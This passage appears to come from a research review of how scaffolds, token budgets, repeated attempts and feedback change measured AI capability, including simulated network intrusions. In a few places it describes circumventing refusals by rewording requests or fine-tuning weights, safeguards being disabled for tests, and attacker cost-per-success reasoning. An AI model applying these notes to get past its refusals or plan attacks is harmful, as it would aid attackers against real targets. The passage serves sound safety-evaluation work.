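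Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, because costs had risen unpredictably in pilot runs. A scaffold that makes a model plan or check its work plausibly helps most when the model doesn't already do so. So the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how people would normally use these models for hard tasks.

### How one scaffold helps some models and hurts others

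Scaffold effects would be easier to handle if a good scaffold raised every model by about the same amount. The results of Li and colleagues on Terminal-Bench 4, from which they used 63 hard command-line tasks, show how far this is from true:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
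| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude did best in OpenHands and worst in PI, and GPT did the opposite. Only one run counts per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to chance.

To find out what produced such differences, Li and colleagues compared runs in which the same model attempted the same task in different scaffolds. In 180 of the 192 cases they examined where something went wrong and the agent responded, the model itself began the repair. The scaffold mainly helped by reporting the failure in a form the model could use, but scaffolds often failed to do this. PI's command line has no default time limit, and 34 runs in it hung on a final command that never returned, so the model received no error message to act on. GPT-6 Astra usually avoids this problem by setting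 its own time limits.

OpenHands has a safeguard that stops a run after the model repeats the same failing action several times. It stopped 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had kept sending an edit command without its required content. In one of those 48 runs, Kimi had worked out a complete design but had not yet written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. Kimi scored highest in the openJiuwen scaffold on all three sets of tasks. When a limit on output length cuts a reply short, openJiuwen prompts the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero.

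The scaffolds in Starace's study also differed in how often runs recovered from errors. On the harder questions, runs that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with the three-role scaffold and 51% with the plan-first one. A rater may catch errors, or a written plan may help a run continue after a failed step, but Starace tested neither explanation. ReAct also made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the other two, so its runs may have had more errors to recover from.

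When a scaffold raises some models' scores and lowers others', the effects partly cancel in an average over the models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. The average score across models was between 87.3% and 92.1% for every scaffold. But one Qwen model scored 93.6% when the scaffold included a reviewer and 82.1% when it could find the rules only by searching, while the score of one of the DeepSeek models hardly changed. With 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that scaffold effects differ between these models is suggestive but not conclusive. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports similar cancelling across benchmarks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific work, and neither product was consistently better across models or fields.

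*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, seems to show that scaffolds matter little. Across 642 software tasks, differences between tasks explain 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, while the model explains 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The last two shares are small partly because a single pass or fail is very noisy. If about half of all runs succeeded, scaffolds' success rates would typically differ from their average by about 3 percentage points, and models' by about 8. A share calculated for the scaffold alone would also miss cases where a scaffold helps one model and hurts another. Still, 3 points is a small difference, and it may be typical of well-built scaffolds on familiar repair tasks. Token use varied more, at least for some models. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold.

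### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A single reversal could be an accident of two models and one benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often to expect one, using results from 22 benchmarks. Their main data cover nine benchmarks, with 54 model settings, 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 runs. They define inter-scaffold reliability as the degree to which two scaffolds, chosen independently and given the same tasks, would put the models in the same order. When there are many tasks, their formula reduces to

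**inter-scaffold reliability ≈ M / (M + S)**

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and S is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. A scaffold that raises every model equally adds nothing to S, because it leaves the order unchanged. If M and S are equal, the reliability is 0.5.

The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test on scientific code. At 0.15, S is nearly six times as large as M, so the order of the models in one scaffold is a poor guide to their order in another. The estimates are rough because most of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and few models had run in all of them. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost zero to 0.58, but the interval for CORE-Bench Hard begins at 0.63, so the benchmarks appear to differ.

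Adding tasks to a benchmark does little to make its model rankings more reliable. It averages out the luck of which problems the benchmark contains, but doesn't change S. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing models in more scaffolds would reduce the problem directly.

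In the same data, rankings of complete systems, each a model together with its scaffold, have a reliability of 0.94 or higher. A developer can therefore dependably compare its own product with others using one scaffold per model. But a group that steals or downloads a model will use its own scaffold, and the developer's ranking may not apply to the resulting system.

Two scaffolds with similar totals may also solve different problems. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted the issues that five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, had solved on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues. The best agent solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. GPT-4o could therefore solve 37 issues in other scaffolds that it had not solved in the best one.

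Luck probably accounts for some of those 37. Hao and colleagues don't compare their result with five runs of a single scaffold, which together would also have solved more issues than any one run. A model with a 50% chance of solving an issue would solve it at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Hardy and colleagues offer some separate evidence that the scaffold matters, putting the probability at 84% that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. In an argument that a model can't carry out an attack, failure on one crucial step, such as getting past a particular defence, is therefore weaker evidence than the overall score suggests. The model might have managed that step with another scaffold that gets the same total score.

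### Models trained in a particular scaffold

A model may also do badly in a scaffold because its training accustomed it to a different one. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models of about 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified. They compared models that other groups had fine-tuned for software work with the untuned models underneath. Most such training data comes from runs in OpenHands. The table gives the share of issues solved for two of the fine-tuned models, each to the right of its base:

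| Scaffold | Qwen3-30B (base) | Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Qwen3-32B (base) | SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 23.2% | 44.2% |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 8.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 8.0% | 37.6% |

An evaluator who tested the Nebius model only in mini-SWE-agent would have measured a score of 20.4%, well under half of what it could do. The SWE-Lego model scored lower in OpenCode than its base model because it wrote tool calls in a format OpenCode could not parse, and most of its runs contained no usable action. Two other models failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict over context length.

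Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the sensitivity to scaffolds, because the base models' scores vary by fewer points across scaffolds. The difference mostly disappears when the variation is measured in proportion to the scores. The untuned Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its best score in its worst scaffold, and the Nebius model loses 59%. Fine-tuning clearly caused the SWE-Lego model's failure in OpenCode, but part of the remaining drop may be because mini-SWE-agent is hard for small models to use.

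They suspect that a model mainly learns a way of planning from its training scaffold, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. Asking two of the models to write a plan first raised their scores by about 2 points in both Claude Code and OpenCode, far less than most of the gaps. Plans written by a stronger model helped more, but they also bring in that model's knowledge of the problem.

It isn't clear how far this applies to frontier models. Their developers probably train them on a wider range of tools, and METR's results and those of Li and colleagues show no consistent advantage for the developer's own product. The clearest danger is a format mismatch, which can make a capable model seem unable to do a task. An evaluator can spot this by reading a few transcripts.

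### Safety behaviour in scaffolds

All but one of the comparisons so far measure what a model can do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how models behave and found much smaller effects for most scaffolds. The October 2026 version analyses 60,112 scored answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A ReAct scaffold and a scaffold with a second copy of the model as critic each lowered the average share of safe answers by 0.8 points compared with asking the model directly. Gringras had set 2 points in advance as the margin for a negligible effect.

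The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. Most of the test questions were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split them. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, four of the five models tested regained 40% to 91% of what they had lost, but it made no difference for the fifth, Llama 4.

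That led to a separate experiment on question format. Asking the same items as open questions instead of multiple-choice ones raised the safety scores by about 5 points for bias and 20 for sycophancy. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open ones, so these gaps may partly reflect the difference in marking. Even so, question format affected the average more than ReAct or the critic did.

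This is consistent with the large gaps on GAIA or Terminal-Bench. A model can answer a question about bias in one reply. The ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the model called no tool in about three-quarters of the ReAct runs. A scaffold has far more influence when the model can complete the task only by acting through it. Small average effects can also include large changes for individual models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

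### Whether better models need the scaffold less

Some results suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve, perhaps because a more capable model needs less help to plan, check its work and recover from errors. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in public results on SWE-bench Verified, replacing mini-SWE-agent with OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. On Starace's easier questions, with the disrupted runs left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

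On harder tasks the pattern disappears or reverses. The same three models had gaps of 26, 22 and 28 points on Starace's harder questions, although the registered prediction was that stronger models would vary less. Hu and colleagues ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold. OpenCode mainly helped the weaker models repair known issues, but only the stronger models could reliably use its extra features to write whole programs or do open-ended work in a large codebase.

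Adding components to a scaffold does not always raise the score. When Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, structured file-handling tools and task-specific helper agents gave the most dependable gains, while compressing old context and adding general-purpose helper agents could lower the score.

These results make sense if a scaffold's effect depends on how hard the task is for the model. A better scaffold adds little when a model already solves nearly every task in a plain one, or when it solves almost none. On Terminal-Bench 4, the weakest model that Li and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranged only from 3% to 10% across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 5 ranged from 30% to 57%. So scaffold sensitivity probably shrinks on any fixed set of tasks as models master it, then returns when evaluators move to harder tasks. The evidence is thin, since few studies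 vary both model strength and task difficulty, and *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* calls the question contested. But it doesn't support the idea that stronger models will make careful scaffolding unnecessary.

Scaffolds seem to matter most when nobody yet knows whether the model can do the task, which is also when tests of dangerous capabilities are most informative. Scaffolds may also raise scores more on these tests than on the ordinary software and research tasks used in nearly all of these studies. METR pointed out in 2024 that developers have already trained their models for common kinds of work, so easy improvements may remain in areas they have not optimised. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% when it received a scaffold built for finding software flaws, a larger gain than any scaffold produced in the controlled comparisons.

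## Token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, and so did allowing several attempts, which took it from 71% to 100%. An evaluator also has to decide how long a model may work, how many answers it may submit and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied these choices while keeping the scaffold fixed. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also reanalysed AISI's earlier results on two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. One hacking test allowed up to 50 million tokens per run and the other up to 100 million. On the five main benchmarks, each model did ten runs of each task and could submit up to 999 answers per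 run. It had oracle feedback in five of the runs, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. The scaffold replaced older material with a summary when the context window filled up, and ended runs in which the model kept submitting the same answer.

### The success curve

An ordinary score gives the share of runs that had succeeded when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues also record when each success came. Let sᵢ be the final score of run i, and κᵢ the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as 0 before κᵢ and as sᵢ from then on, and the success curve is the average over all N runs:

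**S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t**

For tasks marked right or wrong, S(t) is the share of runs that produce a correct answer within t tokens. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 1 million tokens in one run, 3 million in another and 8 million in a third, and fails in the other two. S(t) is 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2 million tokens would report 20%.

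The curve cannot fall, because a correct answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. S(t) therefore best describes the success rate of a user who can recognise the right answer among several.

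To judge whether a test stopped too early, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

**slope at the cap = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2**

Dividing the gain from a doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives the gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 48% at 5 million tokens and 51% at a cap of 10 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase. The score was still rising at the cap, so 51% is a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth.

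A flat curve is harder to interpret. On four of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and few ran out of tokens. The models had stopped producing new answers in that scaffold, but might have produced some in a different one. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve apparently flattened because the model got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview's flattened because it had already completed most of the steps.

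### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares scores at the token budgets that published tests typically use with scores at the study's much larger caps. Where published budgets vary, the comparison uses the highest. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
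|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, when they reached the token cap. The total gain was small, but the budget rose by only about a third, and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was close to that of FrontierMath. Many published TerminalBench runs stop far earlier, at the equivalent of about 1 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench show much less sign of further gains, at least in this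 scaffold.

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The study used only 12 of its problems, so each is worth about 8 percentage points, and the gains varied widely between models. The scores are also out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Token budgets, like scaffolds, probably affect scores less once models can solve nearly every problem on a benchmark.

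The hacking results matter most for dangerous capabilities. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. That regularity helps with forecasting, but it also means that further gains require rapidly growing budgets. If a doubling adds 5 points, another 20 points take 16 times as many tokens.

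These differences probably depend less on the subject than on whether a model can use extra tokens to check its work. In a hacking task, it can try a command, read the error and try something else. With a medical question, it has nothing to test an answer against, so a longer run may only produce more versions of the same answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, falls in between, perhaps because it allows some checking. McFadyen and colleagues ran it without tools, but a second try at a question with a short exact answer can still be right.

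### Why a fixed budget can hide more of a newer model's ability

Suppose a test has 50 short tasks, which take less than 2.5 million tokens, and 50 long ones, which take more. An older model can solve 40 of the short tasks and none of the long ones, however long it works. A newer model can solve 45 short tasks and 30 long ones. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, they score 40% and 45%. With a much larger budget, they score 40% and 75%. The low cap therefore reduces the newer model's score by 30 points without affecting the older model's.

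Real tests show a similar pattern. AISI found that across 289 software and hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time the task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models have only just become able to do. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

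Token budgets have a large effect on time horizons. AISI defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For the best models on its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours a couple of months earlier. Lyptus Research found a similar effect. According to The Decoder, it measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

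The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the hacking horizons AISI measured doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. At the midpoints of those ranges, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by about 5 at the smaller budget and 16 at the larger.

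AISI nevertheless kept the 2.5-million-token cap for its published trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes models comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. A low cap can keep an ageing test useful for ranking models, but the capped results are a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

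Newer models gain more from extra tokens on some benchmarks but not on others. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's success rate rose with more tokens once the model had begun to solve tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the models' ranking by steepness almost exactly matched their order of release. The link was weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and close to zero on the other three benchmarks. On four of the six benchmarks, newer models also used fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, so they can do more with a fixed budget. On most benchmarks, however, the larger change was that they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently. Fixed budgets therefore understate newer models' capability most on long tasks where the model can check its progress, and hacking is one of the clearest cases.

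### What repeated attempts add

Misusers are rarely limited to one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But a benchmark score of 5% is an average over tasks, and quite different patterns can produce the same average:

| What lies behind a 5% score | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
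|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 5% chance on each attempt | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| A tenth of tasks have a 50% chance, the rest none | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| A twentieth of tasks always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Evaluators can only tell these cases apart by running each task several times and looking at each task's results separately. Most test sets probably contain a mixture, so applying the formula to the average score will overstate the gain from repeated attempts.

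The bottom row is reassuring only for a particular target, because a hospital whose network the model can't break into stays safe after any number of attempts. But some attackers don't care which target they hit. If 5% of hospitals are always vulnerable and an attacker tries 20 at random, the chance of getting into at least one is again 64%.

Success rates estimated from a small number of runs are very uncertain. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. If the true success rate on Cooling Tower is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. But 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, which puts that chance between about 44% and 99%.

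The same problem weakens a claim that a model cannot do something. A model that fails all five of its runs could still have a success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 5%. At that rate, an attacker with 20 attempts could have a 64% chance of at least one success.

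An evaluator can make more attempts without using more tokens by splitting one budget between several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, the ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks they added only 3 to 6 points, and they helped only when the total budget was near the cap, because a short run at a long task ends before making useful progress. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run.

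Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that submits 20 different wrong answers will pass 18% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader was a language model. Two stronger models agreed that the grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gains.

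### What oracle feedback adds

Splitting a budget between ten runs helps a real user only if the user can tell which run succeeded. Oracle feedback removes that difficulty, and its effect depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate rose from the first answer in a run to its highest level later. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose by 25.2 percentage points with feedback, roughly doubling to about 50%, and by 9.3 points without feedback.

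Learning only whether an answer is correct still helps a model that has several plausible candidates, because it can rule out a wrong one and try another. Without feedback, the models usually settled on an answer and repeated it, which ended 98% of their runs. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model with unlimited tries could have gone through all the options.

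On SWE-Bench Pro, allowing further answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. A model that can run its own code already gets much of the information an oracle would provide.

The 9.3-point gain without feedback is still a generous estimate of what a user would get, because it includes runs in which the model gave the right answer at some point and then abandoned it. A user with a dozen different answers and no way to check them wouldn't know which one was correct. A small pilot suggested that a language model could often pick out the right answer on some benchmarks, so users might be able to recover part of this gain.

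McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where something outside the model can verify the result, such as running code or a formal proof. Many steps in a computer intrusion are like this, such as trying a password or trying to crash a program. An attacker sees the result within seconds and can try again, although on a defended network a failed try may set off an alarm.

Feedback on other tasks is slow, expensive or incomplete. A laboratory procedure might take weeks and use up expensive materials before it fails, and the failure may not show which step went wrong. Twenty attempts could take more than a year. A fraudster whose message gets no reply doesn't know whether the target saw through it or never read it, and may not get another chance with the same person. On such tasks, a test with instant and accurate feedback overstates what most users could achieve.

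Some tasks never produce a clear answer. Someone who spreads propaganda may never learn whether it changed anyone's vote, and a researcher may not know for years whether a research direction was a good one. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included research tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without a reliable signal of success, neither the model nor its user can easily tell which of many attempts to keep, though these results don't show that more tokens would fail to help.

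So the right feedback condition depends on the harm under study, and a single attack may need more than one condition. For example, an evaluator could reasonably tell the model at once whether it has broken into a computer, but not whether the files it stole are the valuable ones.

### Which budget represents which attacker

A token budget is also an assumption about how much an attacker will spend. In AISI's tests with Irregular, a run of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If costs are roughly proportional to tokens, a run capped at 2.5 million tokens costs about 50 cents, and few serious attackers would give up after spending that little.

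For hacking tasks like AISI's, even poorly funded attackers can afford the largest budgets that evaluators normally test. The lowest tier in Zhang's scheme of threat actors has less than $1,000. At $10 a run, $1,000 buys 100 runs of 50 million tokens, while AISI usually makes five or ten runs per task. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs, ten test runs would most likely all fail, but an attacker with 100 independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one success. RAND's tier for a single proficient attacker has a budget of up to $10,000, enough for 1,000 runs.

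Token costs are therefore unlikely to stop a novice. Skill, access to a model without safeguards and the target's defences probably matter more, though skill may be becoming a smaller barrier. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive operations. They warn that capabilities have outgrown simpler test settings and that assessments now need active defenders.

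Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a $10 run succeeds one time in five, each success costs $50. The cost per success is high when the budget for each run is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who knew this curve would stop each run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start again. That budget is a sensible choice for estimating what an economical attacker would do, but it can miss the hardest tasks, which models solve only late in a long run.

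As prices fall, each attacker can afford more. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 worth of tokens today and the price of the same work halves every year. After three years the attack would cost $1,250, and during the fourth year Zhang's poorest tier could afford it. If a developer had released the model's weights because only wealthy groups could afford the attack, that reasoning would no longer hold, even though the model hadn't changed.

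The price per token can also rise from one model to the next. Falcon Internet lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model with a higher price per token can still be the cheaper way to get a result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a well-secured network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it at any observed budget. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at about $50. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary subscriber couldn't count on the same result.

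Reports on harmless uses of GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of how much work a given budget now buys. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the newsletter Latent.Space (2026), puts the cost of using the model as an engineer at under $6 an hour and describes single runs that stayed coherent over billions of tokens. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a cost of $571 for a day of playing a video game, or about $24 an hour. At those rates, $1,000 would pay for roughly 40 to 170 hours of work. A budget of 50 million tokens was generous in early 2026, but could soon represent what an attacker with little time or money could use.

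Evaluators can't match a state's budget, so they have to extrapolate. If a state spends 1,000 times as much per attempt as the evaluator did, its budget is about ten doublings larger. At 5 percentage points per doubling, a measured 30% would become 80%, but only if the curve kept its slope far beyond the tested range. McFadyen and colleagues found curves that flattened well before their caps, so a straight-line forecast could be much too high. It could also be too low if the state had a better scaffold. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

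Some regulation avoids the question of budgets by considering only the model's training. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Whether a model meets that threshold doesn't depend on whether a user spends 50 cents or $50,000 on running it. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* proposes that developers' own safety frameworks account for realistic use with large amounts of computation. To apply that proposal, a developer would have to say who the realistic users are, how much they can spend and how often it will update that estimate.

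## How restrictive test conditions understate danger

An evaluator may face constraints that an attacker does not, such as a small token budget or a weak scaffold. The evaluator may also lack a tool the attacker has, or may have to test a version of the model that refuses requests the attacker could get answered. Each of these constraints can lower a model's score without making the model less dangerous.

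### Project Naptime and missing tools

In two *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) tests, Meta asked models to find and exploit flaws in small programs. All the models did badly, and Meta concluded that, in their current state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single input that would crash or exploit it. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or see the effect of its input, whereas human researchers repeatedly form a guess and test it. Project Naptime, Google's scaffold, let the model browse the code, use a debugger and run Python scripts. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the scaffold checked each submitted solution automatically.

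Google reran both tests on GPT-4 Turbo. The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

| Test and set-up | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt with better crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The well-known rise in score from 5% to 100% comes from the buffer overflow test, in which the model must make a program write more data than the reserved memory can hold. Meta published the 5% score, and Google got 2% with the same prompt. Most of the rise came from giving the model tools and room to reason, and repeated attempts alone explain little of it. With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts raised the score to only 20%, and every solution was partial.

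Much of the initial problem with the memory corruption test was the grading. The model had to crash a program, but the same input did not always crash it. When Google added software that detects memory errors reliably, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt rose from 0.12 to 0.26 on one attempt. Naptime's tools then added only 0.06. Google's summary gives a larger improvement for this test, from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper, and many of the programs could be crashed in an easy way that nobody had intended. The table shows the results after Google removed this flaw.

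The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow test didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw, and at first neither did Google's. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 in Naptime with 20 attempts. Its score rose to as much as 0.72 after Google added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Meta's scores were therefore poor evidence that the models lacked the ability. But Meta may still have been right at the time about the models' practical importance. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. These puzzles always contain a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of real security research is deciding where to look.

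Models have since improved at that part of the work. Google's follow-up project, Big Sleep, found a real flaw in a widely used open-source program, according to a team statement in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quoted by Hasnain. The team still thought that a conventional automated testing tool built for the same target would probably have been at least as effective. The two OpenAI models that solved Zero Energy also had to find their own way in, because AISI had not planted a route for an attacker. A claim that the best models can't do this kind of work would now be hard to defend. Missing tools still matter for harder targets, and for less-studied dangers where evaluators have had less practice at choosing tools.

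### Two scores for the same model

In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.21 on a subset of the research problems in RE-Bench, where 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same subset.

Anthropic's newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.24 in the same round of tests. Scores rose by 0.03 from one model to the next, while the two testers' results differed by 0.30. Someone who used Anthropic's scores to judge how close the newer model was to a danger threshold could have been badly misled, even if the comparison between the two models was fair.

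The difference between the two numbers may come from a better scaffold at METR, but the testers may also have used different time limits or different rules for counting repeated attempts. When Google DeepMind recalculated its result on its own AI research test to allow several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. We therefore can't assume that the whole 0.30 is lost capability.

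Both Claude models are long out of date, and these scores no longer affect any release decision. METR now has access to some companies' internal models and could find a discrepancy like this before release. But an outside check works only if the developer and the tester publish enough about their test conditions for others to compare them.

### Refusals and versions without refusal training

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test because it declines to try. For a single run,

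**score = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when the model tries**

If a model refuses 60% of the time and succeeds in half of the remaining runs, it scores 20% (0.4 × 0.5). But an attacker who gets past the refusals has a model that succeeds half the time. Rewording a request sometimes gets past them, and someone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

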